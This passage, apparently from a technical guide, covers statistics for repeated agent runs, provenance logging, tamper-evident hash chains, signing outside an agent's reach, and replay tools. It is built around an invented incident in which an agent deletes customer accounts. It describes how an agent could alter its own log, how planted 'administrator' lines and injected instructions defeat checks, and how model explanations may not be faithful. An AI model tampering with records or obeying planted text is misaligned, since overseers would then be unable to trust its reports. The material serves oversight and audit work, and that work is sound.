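If the new version fixes five cases and breaks one, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. If it fixes 14 and breaks 10, the totals are the same but the standard error is 4.9 points, and pairing has helped very little.

Random variation alone can produce many such changes. In ORAgentBench, 33 of the 107 tasks had mixed results over three identical runs. Each of those tasks differs in two of the three pairs of runs, so two runs disagreed on an average of 22 tasks. An operator who compared one run of each version might spend days investigating 22 apparent fixes and regressions that had nothing to do with the update. Running each version several times per case and comparing the success rates for each case makes real changes easier to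 recognise.

Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 written guidance on planning methods. It passed 20 of the 32 easy tasks without the guidance and 15 with a basic version, a drop of 15.6 percentage points. They ran each condition once and call the result descriptive only. In their repeated runs of DeepSeek, the pass rate on easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If GPT-5.4 varies by a similar amount, chance could explain some or all of the drop.

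Rare failures are even harder to compare. In the flight task, the larger model broke the rules or produced unusable code in 12 of 156 runs, and the smaller one did so in 6 of 156. If the two models were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 22% of the time. An operator would need roughly 440 runs of each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% failure rate and a 10% one.

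A result for one harness may not apply to another. The larger model raised the average score by 0.0152 with pi but by only 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. The operator should therefore test the combination of model and harness it intends to use. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model still scored higher on average, but pi's extra gain was no longer statistically clear.

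### When runs are not independent

The formulas for intervals, bounds and sample sizes all require independent runs. In an extreme case, the company might run its 20 tests on a deterministic inference engine with the same seed and identical tool results. All 20 would be copies of one run, and the upper bound on the deletion rate would be 95% instead of 14%. To measure a rate on such a system, the operator has to change the seed for each run.

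Partial dependence is more common. Runs on the same afternoon may share a slow server, and runs that use the same writable layer may share leftover notes. If the operator makes n runs in groups of g, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent runs is:

```
effective runs = n / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ)
```

Twenty runs in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same group, count as about 6.7 independent runs. If no run deleted anything, the upper bound on the deletion rate would be about 36%.

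*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restores its 23 business applications to a defined starting state before every run, so that nothing left over from earlier runs affects the result. An operator cannot reset a hosted model this way but can check for drift. In the flight task, the larger model's average was the same to four decimal places in the first and second halves of its runs. However, the authors ran the two models on different days and acknowledge that a change at the provider could have contributed to the difference between them. An earlier, smaller set of runs that overlapped in time showed a similar gain, which makes that explanation unlikely. Alternating between the old and new versions throughout a test avoids much of the problem, because a slow or altered service then affects both.

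### What repeated runs cost

The 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified consumed 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. Running the two models that Bjarnason and colleagues hosted on their own machines took about 3,500 GPU-hours. A few dozen runs of one task need far less compute, but their cost depends heavily on the harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model and estimated, based on published prices, that a run cost $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code. Most of the difference came from how much of each prompt the provider could read from its cache, which is billed at a lower rate. At those prices, 299 runs would cost about $24 with pi and $556 with Claude Code.

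The operator also has to pay for restored databases, simulated services and people to check the results. If the question concerns only one decision within a run, the operator can resample the model from that recorded point without repeating the earlier steps.

A test for a harmful action can end early if the agent fails. If the company has decided that any deletion of customer records means keeping the approval step, it can stop testing at the first deletion, which might come on the third run. It has to pay for all 299 runs only if the agent keeps behaving well.

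## Recording where each action came from

Repeated runs can show how often the maintenance agent deletes customer records, but not what led to the deletion at 09:41 on the day of the incident. To find that out, the company needs a provenance log, which links each action to the inputs, model output, code and approval behind it. The harness must write this log while the agent works, because the wiki page, the script and the text sent to the model may change or disappear afterwards.

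Developers rarely publish records of this kind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate scientific research. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Operators may keep more records than developers publish, so the 38% figure is weak evidence of what they log privately.

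### The W3C PROV model

PROV is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for describing how something came about. It uses three kinds of item:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file, a web page or a prompt.
- An activity is something that happens, such as an edit or the execution of a script. It can use entities and generate new ones.
- An agent is a person, an organisation or a program that bears responsibility for an activity.

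PROV's "agent" is broader than an AI agent. R. Mehta, who approved the command, counts as one too.

Named relations connect the items. If the maintenance agent writes migrate.py and then runs it, part of the description looks like this:

```
migrate.py          wasGeneratedBy      the edit
run of migrate.py   used                migrate.py
run of migrate.py   wasAssociatedWith   the maintenance agent
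```

An investigator can follow these relations backwards from a result to its origins, or forwards from an input to everything it may have affected.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It records each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response, and it records each tool execution as a separate activity. A relation called wasInformedBy links a tool execution to the model calls it depended on. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks, so an investigator can trace connections between the agent's work and the rest of the system in either direction.

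The scheme was developed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics simulation evaluates options for the next, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose among them. Each choice becomes an input to the next choice, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer who finds a bad decision at layer 2 can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the data back to the sensors, and list the later decisions that relied on that decision.

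The evaluation used a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries but did not measure how much the recording slows the system. Their first implementation stores only the agent's name and identifier, although the scheme can also record the versions of the model and tools. The scheme has no item for an approval, but an operator can add one as an activity that uses the proposed command and is associated with the person who decided.

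### What to record at each step

PROV provides the structure but leaves the choice of contents to the operator. For an agent in a container, a useful log holds at least the following:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Full text of each request, as sent to the model | It contains everything the operator supplied at that step |
| Model requested and model reported | The provider may have used another version |
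| Settings, as sent | They may differ from the ones an engineer intended |
| Raw model output | The harness may have misread or shortened it |
| Tool definitions | Their wording can affect which tool the model chooses |
| Arguments and result of every tool call | They show what the agent asked for and what came back |
| Hashes of files before and after each call, with stored copies | They identify the exact script that ran |
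| Text before and after each compaction | It shows what the summary left out |
| Memory entries read, written or changed | Information may have come from an earlier run |
| Approval, with a hash of the approved content | It shows what the approver allowed |
| Manifest | It lists the versions, settings and file hashes in force during the run |

The manifest records whatever stays the same throughout a run, such as the image's digest, the package versions and the harness version. Without the manifest, an investigator may have the right script but be unable to run it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. The researchers could install the software each notebook listed, but only 1,203 notebooks ran without an error and 879 gave the original result. Missing or unusable software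 libraries were the most common cause of failure.

Compaction, in which the harness replaces old text with a summary, needs its own record because it can remove an instruction without any tool call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which the summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. If the maintenance agent's task had included "never delete an account with payments" and a summary dropped that line, someone reading only the tool calls would think the agent had ignored the instruction.

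Memory can carry information across runs. If the agent read a wiki page last week and saved a note about it, this week's log will show only that the information came from the note. The company therefore has to keep the earlier record for as long as it keeps the note, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend.

The harness itself should also label the source of each piece of text, because a web page can contain a line claiming to come from an administrator. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line of this kind defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem.

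To test how much these fields help, Shah and Kathrotia made 240 multi-step runs and planted a fault in half of them. The faults included injected instructions, constraints lost in compaction and approvals used a second time. With only a log of tool calls, they detected 16.7% of the faults. With full records, they detected 98.3%, traced the same percentage to the step where the fault began, and raised no false alarms. When they removed the links between inputs and outputs, they found the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. Because they designed the fields and chose the faults themselves, the experiment shows that the fields contain the information needed to find those faults, but faults in live systems may be harder to find.

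### The record for migrate.py

Here is what the invented company would have if its harness had kept such a log. The extract covers three of the agent's 40 tool calls. The four-character codes stand for full hashes, and each identifies a stored copy:

```
manifest
  image 90aa, harness 4.2, tool definitions 3f75,
  standing instructions 6d1e

call 12   09:21:37   read_page "test accounts (old)"
  result         page text 7b90
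  approval       not required

call 27   09:38:02   write_file migrate.py
  model call     request a3e8, output 52cf
  file before    none
  file after     migrate.py c41d
  approval       not required

call 31   09:41:08   shell "python migrate.py"
  model call     request e06b, output 18d4
  model          requested "maint-large"
                 reported "maint-large-0812"
  settings       temperature 1, no seed
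  approval       no. 5, R. Mehta, allowed once,
                 for this command and script c41d
  result         "table altered, 1230 rows deleted"
  database log   connection 88, deleted accounts 8e22
```

The last line comes from the database's log. The harness started the script but could not record the instructions the script sent to the database. To connect the two logs, the harness has to record which database connection the call opened.

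An investigator can now work backwards from the deletion:

1. The database log shows that connection 88 deleted 1,230 accounts, of which 1,200 belonged to real customers and 30 were test accounts.
2. Call 31 opened that connection by running the script with hash c41d. The stored copy deletes every account whose last_login column is empty.
3. Call 27 wrote the file with that hash, and no later call changed it.
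4. Request a3e8, which led to call 27, contains the task, the standing instructions and the results of the 26 earlier calls. One of them is the page "test accounts (old)", according to which any account without a recorded login is a test account.
5. No other text in the request gives that rule.

Unlike the approval log, this record identifies the script, the faulty rule in it and the page where the agent had read the same rule. The company can also search for hash 7b90 to find every other run in which an agent read the old page, including runs that have not yet caused visible damage.

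### Binding an approval to its content

Mehta's approval is useful evidence only if the script that ran is the one submitted for approval. The harness can ensure this by hashing the whole proposal before it displays the prompt:

```
approval hash = SHA-256(command + working folder
                        + hash of migrate.py + image digest)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus signs mean that the harness joins the items into one text. The harness stores the hash with Mehta's decision and recomputes it immediately before running the command. Suppose Mehta reads a version of the script that also checks for payments, and the agent removes that check before the script starts. The two hashes will differ, so the harness refuses the command and asks again.

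A background process could still change the file between the second check and the start of the script. Running the script from a read-only copy prevents this. The hash also has to cover any other file the script loads, since a harmless-looking migrate.py could import its delete instruction from one of them. The hash does not cover the rows in the database, which can make an acceptable script destructive.

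An approval also needs a limit on how often the agent can use it. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that carried out an action several times on one approval when they retried a step or resumed after a crash. They recommend that the harness keep an identifier and a usage count for each approval outside the prompt. In the example, "allowed once" means that a second run of the same script would need a new decision.

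*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a working version of this idea for code changes. Tracekit Box is an open-source system that runs each agent in its own small virtual machine. When the job ends, the agent's changes leave the machine as a list of edited files. A separate program then allows or refuses each file based on its path, SHA-256 hash and other details. Before writing anything to the user's project, the system waits until that program has allowed every file and checks that nobody has changed the project in the meantime.

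The hash proves which script Mehta allowed, and the harness can also record whether it displayed the script's text, but neither shows that Mehta noticed the missing check for payments.

### TRACE and K-Dense

Hagar's election experiments ran on a framework called TRACE, which records nearly everything on the list above about the model. TRACE extends Pi, an open-source harness, and saves the complete context before each model call and, separately, the request sent to the provider. The saved request is the more reliable record of settings, and it would have immediately revealed the temperature error in Khatchadourian's logs.

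TRACE also records the tool definitions, the changes to files, and how the harness selected each memory, turned it into text and inserted it. Pi normally loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the machine. TRACE switches this off so that a researcher's setup cannot affect an experiment, and it lists whatever each session loads. The agent cannot see the logging code. Hagar designed TRACE for controlled experiments, where approvals and tampering matter less than in a live system.

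K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer, also uses Pi, but its records focus on files. For every tool call, the application adds a line to a text log, recording the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and a hash of each file the call read or wrote. The log is built from the agent's observed actions, not from the model's own account of them.

The application cannot always tell by watching the agent which step changed a file, so it labels each link between a step and a change according to the evidence. When a tool specifies the file it edits, the application labels the link "observed". When the agent runs a script, the application compares the working folder before and after. If two steps overlap and either could have made a change, it labels the link "inferred". If the only evidence is the model's statement, it labels the link "declared" and never upgrades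 it.

Brueckner and colleagues report that the log does not record the versions of Python and its libraries, the random seeds, the version of the application, or steps that run on rented remote machines. The application can miss a very short command at the start of a run, and it misses any rewrite that leaves a file's size and modification time unchanged. It doesn't hash files above 512 MB, and it shortens tool inputs above 4 KB, but it marks the affected step in each case.

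If migrate.py exceeded the 4 KB limit, the log would hold only a preview of the script and its hash, and nobody could recover the full text from these if the agent later deleted the file. The deletion of customers would not appear among the file changes, because the database is outside the working folder.

The K-Dense agent may also be able to alter its log, because it can run shell commands with the researcher's own permissions and the log is an ordinary file in the project folder. Brueckner and colleagues emphasise that the agent has no tool for writing to the log, but they describe nothing that would stop a shell command from changing it.

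### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the previous hash:

```
H_i = SHA-256(H_(i-1) + entry_i)
```

The three calls from the example would give the chain below. Real SHA-256 values have 64 characters; these are invented and shortened to four:

```
H_0 = 0000   (a fixed starting value)

entry_1   call 12 read page 7b90
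H_1 = SHA-256(H_0 + entry_1) = 4f1a

entry_2   call 27 wrote migrate.py c41d
H_2 = SHA-256(H_1 + entry_2) = 9c27

entry_3   call 31 ran migrate.py c41d
H_3 = SHA-256(H_2 + entry_3) = d803
```

Suppose someone wants to hide the faulty script and changes c41d in entry 2 to the hash of a harmless script. An auditor who recomputes H_2 gets 61be instead of 9c27. If the forger also replaces H_2 with 61be, the auditor gets 7a40 for H_3 instead of d803. The forger therefore has to replace every later hash.

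Anyone who can edit the whole file can easily change it and recompute all the hashes, because SHA-256 is public and needs no password. The chain is then consistent again, and only a copy of the original hash, d803, held somewhere else will reveal the change.

| What happens to the log | Whether checking the chain reveals it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits, removes or reorders an earlier entry but leaves the later hashes | Yes |
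| Someone removes the last entries | Only with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere |
| Someone replaces the whole chain | Only with a copy of a hash held elsewhere |
| The harness never records an event | No |
| The harness records a false entry | No |

Nothing done to the chain afterwards can restore a missing record or correct one that was wrong when written. If the agent opens a connection that the recorder does not watch, the chain will omit it and still be valid. If the harness hashes migrate.py before the agent's final edit, the chain will contain the hash of an earlier version. The operator can reduce these errors by comparing independent records, such as the harness's log and the database's.

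A copy elsewhere protects only the entries that existed when the operator made it. If the company sends the latest hash to another machine every hour, a forger has up to an hour to rewrite new entries without contradicting any copy.

### Signing outside the agent's reach

A signer can use a private key to digitally sign each record or the latest hash in the chain, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger who recomputes the chain still cannot sign the result without the private key.

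The protection fails if the key is in the agent's container. An agent that follows planted instructions could then write a false entry and sign it correctly. The recorder has the same weakness, because a process in the container could stop it or feed it false information.

Tracekit, a recording tool from the company Cygnux Labs, keeps its signer in a separate process that the agent cannot reach. The signer can sign only what it receives, so an agent with an open network connection might bypass it. Tracekit Box therefore gives the virtual machine no network card. A program on the host controls starting commands from the host, opening connections and returning changed files, and it requests a decision from the signer before each of these actions. The signed records for each job form a hash chain.

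When a record is missing, an auditor cannot tell whether the event never happened or the system failed to record it. Tracekit Box therefore will not start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses an unrecorded mode. If the signer stops responding, the system rejects every later command and connection. If the system loses a record that an auditor would need, such as the use of a password, it stops the machine and tries to log the loss. The drawback is that a fault in the logging system halts the agent's work.

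How much a signature proves depends on who could have used the key. In the simplest setup, the signer runs under the same user account as the program that manages the virtual machines, so the agent cannot forge a record but any other program under that account could. If the signer has its own account, only the machine's administrators and whoever controls that account could forge one. The operator can also have a witness on another machine sign the log's state at intervals, which would expose any later rewriting. Every record Ghosh reports comes from the simplest setup.

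The public tests are still limited. All 13 end-to-end checks passed, and a demonstration run produced 102 signed records that verified. But the checks were scripted attacks, and nobody has reported asking a capable agent to escape. Ghosh also did not measure how much each decision slows the agent.

Tracekit Box also records less of what happens inside the machine than the other two systems do:

| | TRACE | K-Dense | Tracekit Box |
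|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the recorder | In the harness, hidden from the agent | In a background program on the same computer | On the host, outside the virtual machine |
| Model calls | Full request | Model name in the log; conversation in separate files | Address, status and size of requests it can read |
| An agent's own script | Logs file changes in the workspace | Hashes the file | Hashes the file only when it leaves the machine |
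| Main gap for an operator | Designed for experiments | Software versions and remote steps | Commands that a script or agent starts inside the machine |

For the migrate.py run, Tracekit Box would provide strong evidence that the agent connected to the database but might not keep a copy of the script that ran. TRACE would keep the page, the request and the script but would protect them less well against later changes. An operator can combine the approaches by having the harness capture the full text and send hashes of it to a signer on the host.

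### Storage, secrets and personal data

Recording the structure of a run takes very little time and storage. Shah and Kathrotia measured 20,000 log operations in their own software. For most types of record, the typical delay was between 12.5 and 22.1 millionths of a second. Compaction took longer, at 81.6 millionths, because the software compared identifiers before and after. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full text and any check that needs another model call, which would take far longer.

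The full text takes more space, mainly because each request repeats the previous one. If a run starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each of 40 tool calls adds 2,000, the harness sends 41 requests, including the one for the final answer. Saving every request in full would take about 2.05 million tokens, while saving each new piece once would take 90,000, about 23 times less. The log can then store each request as an ordered list of hashes pointing to those pieces. At roughly four characters per token, this reduces the text from about 8 megabytes to less than half a megabyte. Screenshots are much larger, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes or more for a thousand steps.

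Having a model read old logs also costs money. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short factual summary of each run, then used the summaries to check for rule violations. Checking a run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including those used to write the summary, compared with 240,000 when the model reread the run for each rule. On most rules, a model of the same size was at least as accurate with the summaries as with the full runs, but the summaries could miss evidence in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages. A summary of the migrate.py run might well leave out "1230 rows deleted" if that line came at the end of a long output. The company can search the summaries first but should keep the original logs.

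A log with the full text also contains everything the agent saw, including passwords and customer records. The safest way to keep a password out of the log is to keep it away from the agent. Tracekit Box gives the agent a placeholder, and a program on the host replaces it with the real value only in requests to the approved address. The signed record contains the password's name and destination but never its value. Placeholders don't help with customer data, which the agent often has to read to do its job.

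Replacing personal data with an ordinary hash offers little protection when there are few possible values. If account numbers have four digits, anyone can hash all 10,000 of them and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest replacing identifiers in the log with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The full text goes into a separate store with encryption or restricted access.

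Separating the two also makes deletion possible. Removing a customer name from a chained entry breaks the chain. If the chain holds only keyed hashes, the company can delete the text and still verify the order and integrity of the remaining log, though an investigator can no longer read the deleted text. The company has to weigh this loss against its privacy duties and any legal minimum for keeping logs.

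### Whether a logged reason is the real one

Models often write a sentence of explanation before a tool call. Suppose output 52cf begins, "Following the wiki, I will treat accounts without a login as test accounts." Recording this as the reason for the deletion could be a mistake, because the model generated the explanation in the same way as the script, one token at a time, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the rule.

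Brueckner and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that models describe their own reasoning unreliably. In K-Dense, therefore, the agent writes its hypotheses and decisions in a notebook, and the application separately logs what the agent did. In the printer project, by contrast, one example query is meant to find the reasoning behind a decision, and it retrieves the model's response. The response is useful, but it should carry a label such as "declared" so that nobody mistakes it for an observed cause.

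The objection also applies to the provenance graph. Request a3e8 contained the results of 26 earlier calls, and the graph links all of them to the script in the same way. One result was the list of table columns, which included last_login. The model might have chosen the same rule from that column's name even if the agent had never opened the wiki. The wiki page is a strong candidate for the rule's source because it matches the script, but the graph alone cannot show that the script would have been different without it.

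The log is better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If the agent first opened the page at call 35, the page could not have affected a script written at call 27, unless its text reached the model another way, such as through a saved memory. The log can also help identify false explanations. If the model wrote that it had checked for payments but the log shows no such query, the claim is unsupported. Even false explanations should be recorded, because the harness includes them in the next prompt, where they can influence later actions.

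To find out whether the page mattered, the company would have to send request a3e8 to the model many times, both with and without the page's sentence about logins. If the model writes the same rule about as often without the sentence, the page probably did not lead to the deletion, regardless of the explanation.

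## Replaying a recorded run

The invented company's provenance log still holds request a3e8, the text that the model received just before it wrote migrate.py. It also holds the script, the wiki page and the results of the other tool calls. The company can use this record to do parts of the run again. What it learns depends on which parts run afresh and which come from the log:

| What the company does | What runs afresh | What it can establish |
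|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | Nothing | What the log says happened |
| Serves every recorded output and result | The harness | Whether the harness takes the same steps when it receives the same text |
| Runs the recorded script on a restored database | The script and the database | Whether this script and these rows produce the deletion |
| Serves the record up to one step, then runs new code | The changed code | Whether the change would have stopped the recorded action |
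| Sends one recorded request many times | The model, for one output | How often the model chooses the action from that context |
| Restores a recorded point and lets the agent continue | The model and its tools | What tends to happen after that point |

Only the last two rows test the model. When the company serves recorded outputs, the faulty script appears in every replay because it comes from the log.

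### NovaFabric's five modes

NovaFabric is an open-source recorder that saves each run as a folder of files, called a capsule. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes five replay modes, three of which execute nothing.

Forensic mode opens the record for reading and works on every capsule. Semantic mode scores the recorded responses by how similar their text is, not their meaning, so "delete the account" and "do not delete the account" would probably count as close. Exact mode only reports whether a capsule is eligible for exact repetition, which requires a locked list of software versions and a seed on every model call. A capsule can pass this check and still produce different text on a hosted model.

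Mocked mode runs the recorded command again and answers the program's model calls from the capsule. It also serves recorded results from tools that the agent reached through MCP, a common protocol for connecting tools to models. By default, the replay ends with an error if the program makes a call with no recorded answer or finishes without using all the recorded answers. If a new version of the harness skipped the wiki page, for example, the unused page would make the replay fail.

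Intervention mode, which is still experimental, also re-executes the command but lets the operator change part of the record. The running program receives changed model responses, but changed tool results appear only in the new capsule. If an engineer used this mode to replace the old wiki page with a corrected one, the new capsule would contain the correction but wouldn't show what the agent would have done with it.

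Some tool calls have no answer in the capsule. NovaFabric sorts these by the kind of change they can make and runs each one live only if the operator has permitted that kind of change. This matters for migrate.py, because a careless replay could delete the customers again. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but does not block them, so the company should also replay the run in a container that cannot reach the live database. A permissive setting lets the replay continue after a mismatch, and some model calls may then go to the real provider, so the result can mix recorded outputs with new ones.

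A separate evaluation of the system, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), checked whether every model response in a mocked replay came from the capsule and whether the replayed program ran to completion. In the tests, a program could receive every response from the capsule and still fail to finish. The evaluation did not measure whether repeated replays give identical output. The system has since begun serving recorded tool results as well, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili leaves testing that change to future work.

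### Stored results and new model calls

A replay that quietly calls the model or a tool is partly a new run. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, built a recorder whose strict mode rules this out for every operation that the operator has routed through it. Pollard gives each step an identity:

```
identity = hash( identity of the previous step, kind of step,
                 attempt number, input )
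```

In strict mode, Pollard returns a stored result only if the identity matches and the result passes an integrity check. Otherwise the replay fails without calling anything.

Including the previous step in the hash prevents a common error. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, edits it and reads it again. Both reads have the same tool name and arguments, so a cache that compares only those would return the old contents for the second read. Pollard treats the reads as different steps because they have different histories.

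Syed and Silaghi tested strict replay with a detector for outside calls, which found none in 155 observations. Pollard also located all 150 changes they made to recorded paths and rejected all 60 altered results. A cache that compared only arguments wrongly reused results 930 times. These tests show that strict replay returns the stored results without making outside calls, but not that the results were correct when Pollard stored them. Pollard also cannot restore anything outside the record that has changed since. Syed and Silaghi describe reruns on hosted models as "new stochastic experiments rather than exact replays".

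The same distinction appears in the replay rules of PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against the user's authority just before the call runs. A replay feeds the stored model outputs and tool events through the checker again, and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches, including each decision to allow or block a call. A separate live mode calls the model again, and the team labels those results a non-deterministic replication.

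The company could use the first method on its approval step. A replay would show whether the rule for installations still allows the recorded "pip install" command, and whether the hash of migrate.py still matches the one stored with approval 5. R. Mehta's decision has to stay an input, because a replay can't show whether Mehta would allow the script again.

Labelling the two kinds of result correctly also matters for statistics, because twenty replays of the same recorded outputs are only one observation of the model's behaviour.

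### Replaying up to a chosen step

After an incident, engineers usually change something and want to know whether the change would have helped. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for testing this. The developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. Chronicle saves the input and output of every pass through a marked point and numbers the passes, so the first two model calls become agent[1] and agent[2].

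In a full replay, Chronicle serves every recorded output. In a cut-point replay, as Chawla and Koul call it, Chronicle serves some outputs from the record and runs the other steps live, possibly with new code. The developer can choose any steps to run live, but most often has Chronicle serve everything up to a certain step and run the rest.

In one Chronicle test case, a request to sell about $1,000 of shares reaches the order tool as 1,000 shares, and the tool sells about $190,000 worth. The fix is a cap on the value of an order. To test it, Chronicle replays the recorded output of agent[1], which contains the wrong number, and then runs the order tool live with the cap in place. The test passes if the tool blocks the order.

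The evaluation used six such incidents, including an oversized refund, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. Chawla and Koul compared cut-point tests with a simpler method that serves every step from the record:

| Code under test | Cut-point replay | Every step from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool, without the fix | Fails in all 6 incidents | Fails in all 6 |
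| Tool with the fix | Passes in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |
| Tool with a harmless edit | Passes in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |
| 192 deliberately altered fixes | Detects 51 | Detects none |

The simpler method can't distinguish good code from bad because it never runs the tool. It returns the recorded unsafe result no matter what the developer has changed.

Cut-point replay missed 141 of the 192 altered fixes, but none of those let the recorded unsafe action through. In 110 cases, the alteration made no difference for the recorded input. For example, a cap changed from "more than" to "at least" still blocks an order far above the limit. The other 31 alterations changed only details that the test was designed to ignore. A test from one incident therefore covers only one input, so a fix that stops the recorded order may still fail on a slightly different one.

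Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions and made no model calls. This was a fairly easy test, because the six agents used simulated models that always gave the same answers, and each incident had only three steps. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests themselves and do not claim that the results measure how well Chronicle detects faults in general.

Chronicle checks how many times the agent passes each served point, so an extra or missing model call stops the replay. It does not detect a change in the order of the passes if the counts stay the same. It also can't detect a dependence on something that nobody marked, such as a clock or a database.

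For migrate.py, the company could add a gate that blocks any script about to delete an account with payments. A cut-point test would replay the recorded outputs up to call 31, then run the gate and the script on a restored database. The test passes if every paying customer is still in the database. The test needs no model calls, so the company can run it after every change to the gate.

The test should stop at call 31. The recorded output after that call followed the message "table altered, 1230 rows deleted", but with the new gate the agent would receive a refusal instead. It might then correct the script, give up or look for another way to delete the accounts, and nobody can tell which from the old output.

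### The AppWorld study

Whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the operator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured this using AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. They replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Liu and Lu replayed each failure by running the agent's recorded code unchanged in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling the model. They used two methods. The first used the declared settings, which start the random-number generator from seed 123. The second also reset the generator to 123 before each recorded interaction. They replayed each failure twice under each method, for a total of 284 attempts.

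They accepted a case only if both attempts matched the original in everything the code printed, in the database changes and in the test results. The test results were the benchmark's verdict and its counts of passed and failed tests. On this standard they accepted 42 of the 71 cases under the declared settings and 68 with the resets. The gap of 26 cases shrinks when fewer things have to match:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Reset before each interaction | Gap |
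|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Most of the gap came from login tokens. When an agent logs in, AppWorld creates a token with a randomly chosen expiry time. Under the declared settings, the random draws differed from those in the original run, so any token the code printed differed too. The first round of replays stopped at any difference in printed text, which ended 25 cases early.

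Liu and Lu then ran the rest of the recorded code in those 25 cases. In 24 of them, the databases changed as they had originally and the test results matched. The other case ran out of time. Adding the 24 to the original 42 gives 66. With the resets, two further cases had differed only in the wording of an error message. Counting them raises that total from 68 to 70, which is four more than 66.

The four remaining cases under the declared settings printed the right text and received the same test results, but left different data in the phone app, including user records and text messages. The benchmark's tests did not detect this because they check only what each task requires. An operator who looked only at the test results would have seen no difference between the two methods.

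Even when all the checks agree, two replays can differ in ways that affect the next step. Liu and Lu examined one accepted case with 65 interactions and 20 logins. After both methods had finished, the printed text, database contents and test results matched. They then requested a password reset code in each copy. Both copies returned the same reply but stored different data, because their random-number generators had reached different points. When they set both generators to the same point before the request, the difference disappeared.

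Login tokens caused a more serious difference in the same case. The 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but the same token every time with the resets. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the program added a playlist. With the resets, logging out had cancelled that token, so the app rejected the request. The comparison did not cover AppWorld's list of cancelled tokens, which is kept outside the databases.

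The order of the checks can also matter. If Liu and Lu had exported the database changes after running the benchmark's tests, they would have accepted only 35 and 58 cases. In ten of the cases accepted with the resets, the tests had made the export read from the wrong copy of the data. The agent's own data had not changed, and exporting it from the original source fixed the problem.

The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one model's failures, so the acceptance rates may not apply elsewhere. In a small check of 12 cases from another benchmark, every comparison matched. Resetting the random-number generator also worked better than using the declared settings, though the original software may not have done the same. More generally, operators should save the state of random-number generators and login sessions along with the files and databases, at least where later steps depend on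 them.

Liu and Lu replayed fixed code, so a changed token could not affect what the agent did next. A live agent would have read the new text and might have responded differently.

### Resampling from a recorded request

The company has to call the model again to find out what it might have done. It can do this by resampling, which means sending one recorded request many times and counting the outputs without executing any of them.

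Suppose the company sends request a3e8 to the same model version 50 times at the recorded temperature of 1, with a different seed for each call if the server is deterministic. In six outputs, the model requests the deletion with a script that removes every account without a recorded login. The estimated rate is 12%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 24%.

The 12% applies only to that context and that model version. By the time of request a3e8, the agent had already read the outdated wiki page and made 25 other calls. Other runs might never reach a similar point. If half of all runs did, and the rest never produced the faulty script, the rate per run would be about 6%. Deletions would be rarer still if Mehta or a later check stopped some of the scripts.

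The choice of request also affects the answer. Request e06b, which led to call 31, already contains the agent's work on migrate.py. If the company resampled from there, it might find that the model runs the script almost every time, but it would learn very little about why the agent wrote the script.

The company can test the wiki page's effect in the same way, by sending a3e8 another 50 times without the page's sentence about logins. If none of those outputs contained the faulty rule, compared with six before, that would be evidence that the page was a cause, since chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. If five outputs still contained the rule, the company would need many more calls to detect any smaller effect.

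If the provider has retired the old model version, the company can resample only from its successor. The result may help the company decide whether to deploy the new version, but it can't show how often the old one would have requested the deletion. The same problem arises, and is harder to notice, if the provider has changed the software but kept the same name.

### Resampling at OpenAI

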